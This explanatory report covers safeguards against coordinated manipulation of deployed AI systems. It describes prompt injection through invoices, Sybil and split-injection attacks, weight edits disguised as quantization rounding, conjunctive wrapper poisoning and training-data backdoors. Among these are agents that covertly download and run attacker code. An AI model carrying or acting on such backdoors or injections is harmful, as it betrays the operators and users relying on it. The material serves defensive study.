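# Technical safeguards against coordinated manipulation of deployed AI systems

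## What coordinated manipulation is and what the safeguards check

Coordinated manipulation of an AI system is an attempt to change what the system does through several actions planned together. The attacker may be a group, or one person who controls many accounts, documents or pieces of software, and each action may look harmless alone. Organisations that run AI systems can defend against such attacks with cryptographic checks on files, rules that require more than one approval, votes among several models, detectors for hostile input, and mathematical proofs about programs. Most of these safeguards come from older parts of computer security. Each relies on an assumption about what an attacker cannot do, and coordination can often make that assumption false.

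### The parts of a deployed system and who can reach them

A deployed AI system combines a model with instructions, software and sources of data. The model consists of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training produced and that determine how input text becomes output text. The operator places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, before each conversation. Surrounding software passes text to the model and reads the output. In an agent, a system that can act as well as write, the software also carries out actions such as sending an email and returns the results to the model as further input. While the system runs, it receives requests from users and material from sources such as documents, web pages and databases.

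Suppose a company has an assistant that reads incoming invoices, compares them with purchase orders and supplier records, and proposes payments. A thief who wants the company to pay the wrong bank account could attack in several ways. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attackers by what they control. In poisoning, attackers control part of the training data and so shape the model's weights indirectly. Others can alter the weights themselves, for example through a public service for further training. An attacker with "resource control" can change documents or web pages that the system will read later, and one with "query access" can use the system as a customer would. The surrounding software also has the usual weak points, especially its dependence on third-party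 code.

Employees can manipulate an AI system more directly than outsiders can. In *AI Integrity*, a report on secret modifications to AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) count insiders among the main threats because they have legitimate access and know where the monitoring has gaps. Banerjee and Aarne also worry that an attacker could train a poisoned model elsewhere and swap it for the approved one. An insider with access to a live chatbot's system prompt can change its behavior without modifying the weights.

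The data sources deserve more suspicion than they would in ordinary software because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. An accountant would read a sentence printed on an invoice as part of the invoice, but the model receives it in the same form as the system prompt and may act on it. Planting instructions in this way is called prompt injection. Anyone who can send the company an invoice can therefore try to give its assistant instructions.

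### Four forms of coordination

In the simplest form of coordinated manipulation, one attacker uses many accounts. Say the assistant accepts a supplier's new bank details once five contacts at the supplier have confirmed them through a web portal. The thief can register all five contacts and confirm the details himself. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many separate participants. Douceur studied it in *The Sybil Attack* for peer-to-peer networks, which rely on redundancy to survive a few hostile members. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. He considers having a trusted agency certify identities, but the agency must then prevent one party from obtaining several.

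An attacker can also plant several documents that support each other. The thief sends an invoice, a letter announcing a change of bank, and a copy of an amended contract, each by a different route and all with the same account number. The assistant looks for corroboration and finds it, although no single document contains an instruction to the model or anything false on its face. Planted instructions can also be split across sources. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections in which the text in one source only directs the model to another source, which contains the rest.

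Several insiders can divide a fraud between them. For example, a purchasing clerk can add a fictitious supplier to the records and a colleague in finance can approve the payment, all while following the company's rule that two people must handle every new supplier.

The last form combines components that do harm only together. Suppose a plug-in that extracts text from scanned invoices also copies a hidden comments field, and the payment connector takes an account number from the comments whenever the main field is empty. Each behaviour can be defended as a convenience, and a reviewer who tests either component alone will find nothing wrong. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical version inside a single model, in which foreign intelligence officers plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present). This backdoor needs both signs that the code in front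 of the model is American and a particular company or government name. The developer's tests would be unlikely to contain both.

### What each safeguard establishes

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. Dang's *Secure Hash Standard* describes using digests to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was computed. An early NIST hash standard, since superseded, gives the two properties that make this work: it is infeasible to find a file that matches a given digest, or to find two different files with the same digest. The second property matters most against insiders, who could otherwise prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same digest, get the harmless one approved, and then swap them.

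The company can use a hash to check whether the weights it has loaded are the approved bytes. It has to assume that nobody has altered the list of approved digests and that the approval was sound. Vassilev and colleagues recommend the same check for training data from the web. The publisher posts digests, and the downloader checks the data against them. This detects changes made after publication, such as by a new owner of the website, but not poison that was already in the data when the publisher computed the digests.

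A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. She computes the signature from the file's digest and her private key, and anyone with the public key can verify it. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a valid signature is evidence that the data has not changed and that the holder of the private key signed it. This depends on the private key staying secret, as NIST states, and using a conforming product does not guarantee the security of the larger system. Anyone who steals the key can produce valid signatures, and a signer tricked into signing the wrong file also produces a valid one.

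One remedy is to stop trusting any single signer. Under a t-of-n threshold, an action goes ahead only when at least t of n named parties approve it. NIST (2019) gives a toy example in which a dealer splits a secret number between 0 and 10 among five friends, so that any three can recover it. A standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the number in a curve. Let the secret be 7. The dealer picks two further numbers at random, say 4 and 1, and forms

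p(x) = 7 + 4x + x², keeping only the remainder after division by 11.

Friend 1 receives p(1), friend 2 receives p(2), and so on, which gives the shares 1, 8, 6, 6 and 8. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so friends 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret by computing 3·1 − 3·8 + 6 = −15 and adding 22 to get 7. Two friends learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one curve passes through their two points.

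The same idea works for signing. NIST (2026) has called for public submissions of schemes in which the parties compute a signature jointly while the key remains in shares. According to NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, the key stays secret as long as no more than f of the n parties are corrupt, so t is f + 1. Many companies' approval rules rely on software to count the approvals instead of cryptography, and whoever administers that software may be able to skip the count. Either way, the rule checks that enough parties approved and assumes that fewer than t of them are dishonest, deceived or under one person's control. Two colluding insiders defeat a two-person rule, and a thief who takes over the company's login server may defeat it alone by approving under two names. Engineers use the term "common cause" for a single failure that undermines several apparently separate checks.

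A majority vote among models tests whether they agree. Suppose that three models each misjudge 10 per cent of invoices and that their errors are independent. The majority is then wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. If all three misjudge the same invoices, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, no better than a single model. Agreement is therefore evidence of correctness only to the extent that the models' errors are independent, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a model which monitors another may share its failures. They add that researchers have built attacks on several kinds of input at once, so reading an invoice both as an image and as text may not help much.

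Attackers can also sway a majority vote by inventing voters. For example, ten fake voters can outvote nine honest ones. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023) describes this attack in systems such as sensor networks and teams of robots, where attackers create many identities that report similar opinions.

A detector scores each input for how hostile it looks, and the operator chooses a cut-off above which the system raises an alarm. Lowering the cut-off means the detector misses fewer hostile inputs but raises more false alarms on honest ones. When hostile inputs are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than real ones. For example, if ten of 10,000 monthly invoices are hostile, a detector that misses one of the ten and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the honest invoices would give staff about 109 alarms, of which nine are real.

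A detector's verdict relies on the assumptions that new attacks resemble the ones its developers had in mind and that the hostility shows in whatever piece of input the detector scores. The second assumption fails for the thief's three documents, since each may score low on its own. Something similar can happen within one conversation. Vassilev and colleagues mention Crescendo, a jailbreak attack in which a series of seemingly benign messages gradually leads a model to give help it was trained to refuse.

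A mathematical proof can establish that a program has a stated property for every input the mathematical description allows, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. The company might prove that its payment module never releases more than €10,000 in one transfer without two recorded approvals. The proof assumes that the description matches the running software and that the property captures what the company cares about. A thief could still steal €18,000 in two transfers of €9,000 without violating the proven property. Formal verification is also expensive. Vassilev and colleagues note that it has a long history in avionics and cryptography, where companies now use it mainly because regulations require it, and that researchers have yet to scale it to today's large models.

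### Attackers who know the check

An adaptive attacker knows the safeguard and designs the attack around it. Cryptographers have long assumed that attackers know the design, and they define security against all possible attackers within some limit on computing power (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Hashes and signatures have guarantees of this kind, so an adaptive attacker targets the key, the signer or the list of approved digests instead of the mathematics.

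The evidence for a detector is usually much weaker. Its developers collect attacks, run the detector on them and report the share it caught, which is an average over that collection. An attacker doesn't have to draw from the collection and can instead search for inputs the detector misses and send only those, so a detector that catches 99 per cent of last year's attacks may catch none of his. Nasr and colleagues criticise published tests of defences for language models for reusing fixed sets of old attack prompts, and for running generic search methods on small computing budgets without adapting them to the defence. They also don't consider a defence to be real protection just because breaking it takes a few days of computing time, since an attacker can buy that.

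Even an attacker who learns nothing from earlier attempts gains from repetition. If a detector stops 99 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, about 95 per cent. An operator would probably notice 300 attempts from one account and ban the account, but attempts spread over 300 accounts are much harder to connect.

Vassilev and colleagues argue that adversarial testing can still close off many routes of attack and make attacks harder, perhaps enough to deter some attackers. They want people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. However, they cite a theoretical result that makes complete success unlikely: if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it.

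### Safety and liveness

Engineers who design systems with many participants distinguish safety, which means that the system carries out no bad action, from liveness, which means that it does not block good ones. An assistant that never pays anybody is safe in this sense, but it fails at liveness because it also blocks legitimate payments.

Raising the approval threshold makes a bad payment harder to push through but a good one easier to block. Under a t-of-n rule, which requires t of n parties to approve, t corrupt parties can push through a bad payment, and n − t + 1 parties can block a good one by refusing or being away. With three of five, either takes three parties. With five of five, a thief must corrupt everybody, but one absent approver stops all payments. Security Magazine quotes Apostol Vassilev of NIST on both problems in the case of a single key holder, where he says that individuals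 "get corrupted, but they also get sick or go on vacation".

Stricter votes and stricter detectors can both block legitimate actions, which may be the attacker's goal. Fake accounts that report an honest supplier as fraudulent can hold up its payments without moving any money. Enough false alarms may also lead tired staff to loosen the cut-off or approve invoices without checking them, so an attack on liveness can also weaken safety by letting fraudulent payments through.

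## Signed model weights and the compressed copies people run

A company that downloads an openly published model for its invoice assistant needs to know that it received the files the developer released. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, announced a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one signature that covers all of a model's files: the weights, the configuration, any datasets, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model reads.

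### How model signing works

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, maintains a program that implements the format. The program, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), computes a digest of every file in the model's folder, lists the file names and digests in a manifest, and signs the manifest, so a single signature covers the whole folder.

The developer can sign with an ordinary private key or log in through a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. If she logs in, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, notes that this removes the need for long-lived signing keys, which a thief could steal. He could still sign in the developer's name by taking over her account. Sigstore records each such signature in a public log that only accepts additions, so a developer who watches the log can discover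 signatures she did not make, though only after the fact.

To verify the model, the company's copy of the program checks the signature on the manifest and the proof that the log contains the signing event. It then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. The company must also specify whose signature it expects, and Sigstore has no default. Otherwise, an attacker could sign his own model with his own account and pass the check.

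This procedure catches a corrupted download, a swapped weights file, and two files with each other's names. But Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that an attacker who controls the storage can still substitute an older release, perhaps one with a known weakness, or a different model by the same developer. Both carry valid signatures from the expected signer, so the company also has to specify the model's name and version.

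NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue. The security company HiddenLayer, which helped write the OpenSSF announcement, reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting the format too. Far fewer systems seem to check signatures automatically. Kliukovkin, who contributes to the widely used model-serving platform KServe, says that checking signatures when a model loads is still a manual step. KServe downloads whatever files the storage returns and starts serving them. He has proposed that it verify the files first and refuse to start if a check fails or the signature is missing, because an attacker who can replace a model can also delete its signature. The same attacker could then keep the service offline by deleting signatures, but Kliukovkin accepts that risk for the sake of safety.

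Time is a weaker reason to skip the check than it used to be. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that hashing GPT2-XL, a small model by current standards with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their system hashes models on the graphics processor as they load, up to 269 times faster than their baseline. Kliukovkin tested a simpler method, hashing files as they download. For 140 gigabytes of files, this added less than 0.1 per cent to the delivery time, compared with 53 per cent for hashing them in a separate pass afterwards. Both methods check the files only up to the moment of loading, so changes to a running model need other defences.

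### Why the signature does not cover the 4-bit copy

Many people run compressed copies of a model instead of the files that the developer signed. Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each weight in fewer bits, often four. The popular program llama.cpp quantizes weights in blocks and saves the result in the GGUF format.

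Suppose a block contains the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.22. With a scale of 0.05, the program stores the whole numbers 6, −2, 1 and 4. To use the block, it multiplies them by the scale and gets 0.30, −0.10, 0.05 and 0.20. The program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error in each block. It can also prioritize reducing the errors that matter more, using an "importance matrix" of statistics that somebody collected by running the model on sample text.

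The 4-bit file contains different bytes from the 16-bit file and therefore has a different digest. Comparing the two digests does not show how similar the files are, so the company cannot use the developer's signed digest to tell a faithful 4-bit copy from an altered one.

The person who made the copy, usually a third party, could sign it. Liu and Tsai (2026) explain why this does not solve the problem in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. The signature proves that the copy came from whoever holds the key, but someone who put a backdoor in the copy could also sign it validly. CoSAI, an industry coalition that includes Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, recommends linked signatures that record which model each copy derives from. This record helps trace a copy's origins, but on its own it still relies on the copier's word that he made no changes beyond compressing the model.

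The company needs a way to repeat the compression. If it starts from the developer's weights, runs the same program with the same settings and gets the same digest as the copy's, the copy is faithful, whoever made it. Software projects already check ordinary programs this way. Liu and Tsai cite Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, where independent rebuilds exactly reproduce over 96 per cent of the packages in one major release.

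### The audit of popular copies

Liu and Tsai tested how far this would work for quantized models. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. For one file in each repository, they looked for everything an outsider would need to rebuild it: the full-precision weights, the version of the quantizing program, any importance matrix, and the program's build environment, such as the compiler and processor type.

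None of the 198 repositories supplied all of this, partly because the GGUF format has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for each model. They found 19 that named the release of llama.cpp but none that gave the compiler, processor or arithmetic settings used to build it. In 148 of the repositories, only the record of the build environment was missing.

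A score of 0 out of 198 is not evidence that anyone tampered with the files, and it doesn't mean that nobody can rebuild them. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of each of four Qwen models, taken from four of the repositories. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they matched one of the eight files.

Liu and Tsai then supplied two missing settings. The first was the recipe, which sets the precision of each tensor (a table that holds some of the model's weights). A model card may describe a file simply as "Q4_K_M", a 4-bit format, even though the publisher kept some tensors at higher precision. The downloaded file's header lists these choices, but the program's standard preset does not reproduce them. The second setting controls how the program rounds certain calculations. With both settings, they rebuilt the weights of seven of the eight files exactly on an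 Intel-style (x86) machine.

The same settings worked for only five files on an Apple machine with an ARM processor. In the other two, all-zero blocks were stored with different codes for the same values, so the models were numerically identical but the digests differed. The eighth file failed everywhere. Its publisher had used an older release of llama.cpp that adapts itself to the processor it is built on, and none of the six builds that Liu and Tsai tried matched more than about half of the file's tensors.

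All four repositories come from one publisher, who discloses more than most, so seven out of eight probably makes the rest of the 198 look better than they are. Liu and Tsai claim only that a verifier willing to guess the environment can rebuild at least three of the audit's representative files.

The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. For one model, Liu and Tsai had the same sample text and the named software release, yet none of the 186 entries they computed matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was about five parts in 100,000. When they quantized the model with their own matrix, 141 of its 335 tensors differed. A publisher who wants others to check a copy therefore has to provide the matrix and its digest.

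### Why different machines produce different bytes

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after most operations. A machine that keeps three significant digits would compute 1.23 × 1.45 − 1.78 as 0, because it rounds the product, 1.7835, to 1.78 before subtracting. Many processors can also multiply and add in a single operation that rounds only once, at the end, which gives 0.0035.

The compiler, which turns source code into processor instructions, decides whether to merge the two operations. The recent releases that Liu and Tsai tested merged them by default on the ARM machine but not on the x86 machine. When two candidate scales for a block are almost equally good, the tiny difference that merging makes can change which one is chosen. A different scale can then change the stored numbers throughout the block.

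Each build gave identical output every time Liu and Tsai repeated a run on the same machine. Between the two machines, the default builds' output differed for three of the four quantized formats tested. A compiler option that forbids merging made the output match for all four. It had no measurable effect on quality, since a standard measure of how badly the model predicts text rose by 0.06 per cent, which was within the margin of error. A developer proposed the option for llama.cpp in July 2026, but the project had not adopted it by September.

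### How much tampering could pass as rounding

A verifier who cannot reproduce the exact environment might accept a copy that differs only slightly from the rebuilt one. Liu and Tsai tested this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, about 1.1 billion of them in the 4-bit format. In one comparison of two honest builds, 0.22 per cent of the weights differed, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor. Deliberately raising or lowering a stored number by one step typically moves its weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as far.

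They therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Across five pairs of honest builds, this share reached 0.19 per cent, so a verifier who wants no false alarms on those builds has to tolerate at least that much. At that threshold, the test caught every copy in which randomly placed one-step edits affected at least 0.2 per cent of the weights. An attacker who stayed just below that level could make about two million edits that would pass as rounding. A verifier who has to allow for more kinds of machine would need a higher threshold.

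However, attackers have no reason to place their edits at random. Liu and Tsai changed only the numbers that represent one chosen word, and kept every change at or below 0.1 standard deviations. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The method worked on two of three prompts. This is a small demonstration on a small model, but it shows that the 0.2 per cent floor is not a security guarantee. With an exact rebuild, by contrast, even one altered weight changes the digest.

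### Checking a sample, or sharing the work

Rebuilding a whole model takes time, so a verifier might prefer to rebuild a few randomly chosen blocks. Suppose that an attacker has altered m of a copy's N blocks. A random block is clean with probability 1 − m/N, so k random checks find at least one altered block with probability of about

1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ.

If 100 of a copy's million blocks are altered, each random check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one. The chance that k checks all miss is about 0.9999ᵏ, which falls to 0.05 after about 30,000 checks. The verifier therefore has to check about 3 per cent of the copy to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered block. For the same chance, the verifier has to check about a quarter of the copy if ten blocks are altered, and 95 per cent of it if only one is.

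Sampling is therefore good at finding widespread damage but poor at finding a small, targeted edit like the one above. It also may not save much downloading. Liu and Tsai calculate that about 810,000 checks would be enough for 100 altered blocks in a model with 7 billion weights. But the verifier also has to confirm that the original weights for the blocks it samples are genuine, and if the developer signed only one digest for the whole file, the verifier must download all 14 gigabytes to do so.

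Liu and Tsai prefer that people share the work of full rebuilds. The person who makes the copy would sign a manifest of everything that went into it. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the process and publish their signed results in a public log for ordinary users to consult.

When the settings guarantee a unique result, one honest report of a mismatch is enough to expose the copy, even if a coordinated attacker sets up fifty fake rebuilders that all report a match. Anyone who doubts the report can repeat the rebuild. This assumes that at least one honest rebuilder has examined the file, which is more likely for a famous model than an obscure one. Users also have to take a single mismatch seriously rather than go with the majority.

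A successful rebuild shows only that the compression was faithful. If someone built harmful behavior into the full-precision weights before they were signed, the rebuild reproduces it. A rebuild can also succeed when the copier chose an importance matrix with bad intent, because the manifest shows which matrix was used but not whether it is harmless.

### Unsigned files around signed weights

Even a perfect check on the weights doesn't cover the other files that shape what users see. An application usually also includes a settings file and a wrapper, a script that reads the settings, inserts the user's request into a template and formats the model's answer. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, built an attack from these two files without changing the model.

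The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the settings file contains digests of the marker and the wrapper. When both match, the wrapper changes the model's answer before the user sees it. If either is missing or altered, the answer goes through unchanged. Simpler versions put a readable condition in the settings or a visible trigger in the wrapper, so a scanner could find the problem in one file. In the combined version, the settings file contains only digests, and a reviewer has to read both files together to see what they do.

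The researchers tried the attack with fifteen models, including GPT-5.4-mini and several open ones. For safety, the payload only added a harmless banner to the answer. Without defences, the banner appeared in 90 to 100 per cent of cases. When Sigstore signatures covered the weights but not the wrapper or settings, it appeared in 73 to 82 per cent.

That drop is not good evidence that signing the weights helps, because a signature on the weights has no effect on a wrapper that runs afterwards. Arif and colleagues report that the hidden condition worked every time, and they attribute the missing banners to how different tasks display and filter answers.

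The attack also needs a secret key, which the wrapper uses to check the marker. The attacker never publishes this key, and it reaches the running system through the deployment settings rather than the downloaded file. An outsider who only uploads a poisoned wrapper would therefore seem to need an accomplice, or some other access, at the company that installs it. Simpler designs would not need the key, but they would be easier to detect.

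Arif and colleagues propose signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and the settings, and verifying all of it when the system runs. They argue that this stops the attack "by construction" but did not test it. The argument is sound for files that someone changes after signing, since any change alters a digest in the manifest. The OpenSSF format already allows such a bundle. However, as Arif and colleagues observe, people who reuse open models edit templates and settings freely, and each legitimate edit would require a new signature.

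Along with the weights, a GGUF file often contains a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. Liu and Tsai cite two 2026 studies in which researchers planted backdoors in such templates without changing the weights. A signature on the whole file covers the template, but Liu and Tsai's own rebuilding trial compared only the weights, because the quantizing program writes local file paths into the metadata, which changes the digest of the whole file. A rebuilder who did the same would miss an altered template, and Liu and Tsai want the signed manifest to include the template.

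Signing the whole bundle also leaves open who should sign it. If the developer of a poisoned wrapper signs the wrapper, settings and weights together, every digest will match. The company is protected only if it requires a signature from someone who has reviewed how the files work together, because this attack was designed to get past reviewers who look at one file at a time.

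## Poisoned training data and backdoors that carry a valid signature

A developer can sign harmful weights without knowing it. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. If an attacker's pages enter the training data, the model may learn a backdoor before the developer hashes or signs the finished weights.

### The 250-document experiment

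Researchers used to assume that such an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1 per cent would be a great deal of text to write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough, whatever the size of the model. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

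The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. The largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

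Each poisoned document opened with a passage from an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the damage to the text is noticeable at that point. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

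The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the smaller share.

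The researchers found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they resumed training a model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chat model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

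Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a deployed model. They chose gibberish as the backdoor's output partly because they could measure it during training, but gibberish is a nuisance rather than a theft. Before releasing a model, developers also put it through post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues found that the backdoors from their main experiments did not survive the post-training they tried, although they note that another team's backdoors survived in larger models. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

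### What a fixed count means for a group of publishers

Suppose an attacker needed 0.1 per cent of the training data. For the 13-billion-weight model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment. Ten people would each have to write 15,500 documents. If 250 documents are enough, each person has to write 25, even when the developer trains a larger model on more text.

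One person could write 250 documents, so a group's main advantage is in getting them into the training data. Souly and colleagues added their documents directly, but a real attacker needs a web crawler to collect the pages, which then have to pass the developer's filters for spam and other low-quality text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) presents a way to measure how much planted content survives these steps. It focuses on ordinary web pages because Wikipedia, the target of some earlier work, supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in one modern training set.

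If one planted page in a hundred survived, the attackers would need to publish 25,000 pages to place 250. A group with many websites could do that and vary the pages' wording and location, so that blocking one site or removing duplicates would not eliminate them all. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a more capable attack, in which intruders break into an AI company and study its filters, then flood public code repositories with material that will pass them.

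Banerjee and Aarne also report a real case. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety training. Pliny co-wrote the account they cite, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

### Whether a few documents can teach something worse

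Later fine-tuning studies support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but they disagree about how many are needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes models comply with harmful requests and began to work reliably at about 50 poisoned examples, in training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion weights. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights, testing a backdoor meant to make an agent covertly use a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up 49 per cent of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

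The two studies define success differently, so their thresholds are not directly comparable. Still, the figure of 250 documents seems specific to one behaviour and one way of teaching it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could teach one of today's leading models a complex scheme for stealing data.

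*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that pretraining poison can do serious harm. It shares two authors with the 250-document experiment. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used three stages of post-training, all on clean data, to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

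The most effective documents stated the false rule in ordinary prose instead of showing the agent misbehaving. They presented the command as normal practice, for example in a note about a routine software fix. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the target's own computers. After post-training, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. With a trigger made of rare characters, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, the largest model's rate was only 10.5 per cent.

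This attack used about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. The largest model still issued the command at least occasionally when poison made up only 0.0005 per cent of the training data, or about 500,000 tokens. But all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the study does not test whether the amount of poison needed stays fixed as training data grows.

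Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, might seem to contradict the fixed count, because they find that damage grows with the poisoned share. However, they measure how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text, not whether a trigger works. They fit the damage with the formula

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If a were 1, cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a tenth. Both findings can be true, and together they are bad news for a developer who hopes to notice poison through a drop in quality. A few hundred documents may install a backdoor while their share is too small to do visible damage. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5 per cent on standard tests, against 58.3 per cent for the clean one.

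### Why every later signature is valid

If a developer hashes a data set that already contains a poisoned page, then signs the weights of a model that has already learned the backdoor, every later digest and signature will be valid as long as nobody alters the files. If the backdoor makes a company's assistant approve any invoice with a certain phrase in the footer, the signature proves only that the company received the exact model the developer released.

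An attacker can also add a backdoor by editing a model's weights after training. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes an attack by the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who changed ten neurons (small computing units) in a model with 8 billion weights. An agent running the edited model worked normally until it met a "connection refused" error, then told the computer to download and run an outside program. Comparing the edited file with the original reveals the change immediately, but a model trained on poisoned data has no clean original to compare it with.

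### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Signatures cannot reveal a backdoor, so the company might inspect the model itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that inspection can fail completely against some attackers. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "reject". A dishonest firm returns a model with a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change to it.

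"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. The paper gives two forms of the proof, depending on what the inspector can see.

The first applies to any classifier, but assumes that the inspector can only submit inputs and look at the answers. The firm adds a hidden check that flips the answer if certain digits of the application, such as the last few of the requested loan amount, form a valid digital signature on the rest. Without the private key, finding even one input on which the clean and backdoored classifiers differ would require forging a signature, so the proof assumes only that the signature scheme is secure. Signed weights rely on the same assumption. Even someone who had seen a few altered applications could not produce another that triggers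 the backdoor. But an inspector who can read the classifier's internals might notice the extra check.

The second form holds even if the inspector has the full classifier and all of its training data, but it covers only special kinds of model. One kind, random Fourier features, converts an input x (a list of numbers) into many waves of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g is a list of random numbers, b is a random offset, and g·x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training only decides how much weight each wave gets. The dishonest firm trains correctly on the correct data but rigs the random numbers. It picks a small secret change s and chooses each g so that g·s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts each wave by half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every wave changes sign, and so does the decision.

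The rigged numbers look random to anyone who doesn't know s. An efficient way to distinguish them from truly random numbers would also solve certain problems that cryptographers believe are intractable, involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for simple neural networks with one hidden layer, relying on the difficulty of finding a small group of fully connected nodes planted in a large random graph.

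These theorems do not show that the backdoors in the poisoning experiments are undetectable. The second form of the proof does not cover models with many layers, such as today's language models. It also requires a dishonest trainer who controls the random numbers, whereas someone who publishes web pages controls only some of the data. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can detect traces of the poisoned examples. Useful scanners may therefore be possible, but this does not show that any existing scanner works on a large language model.

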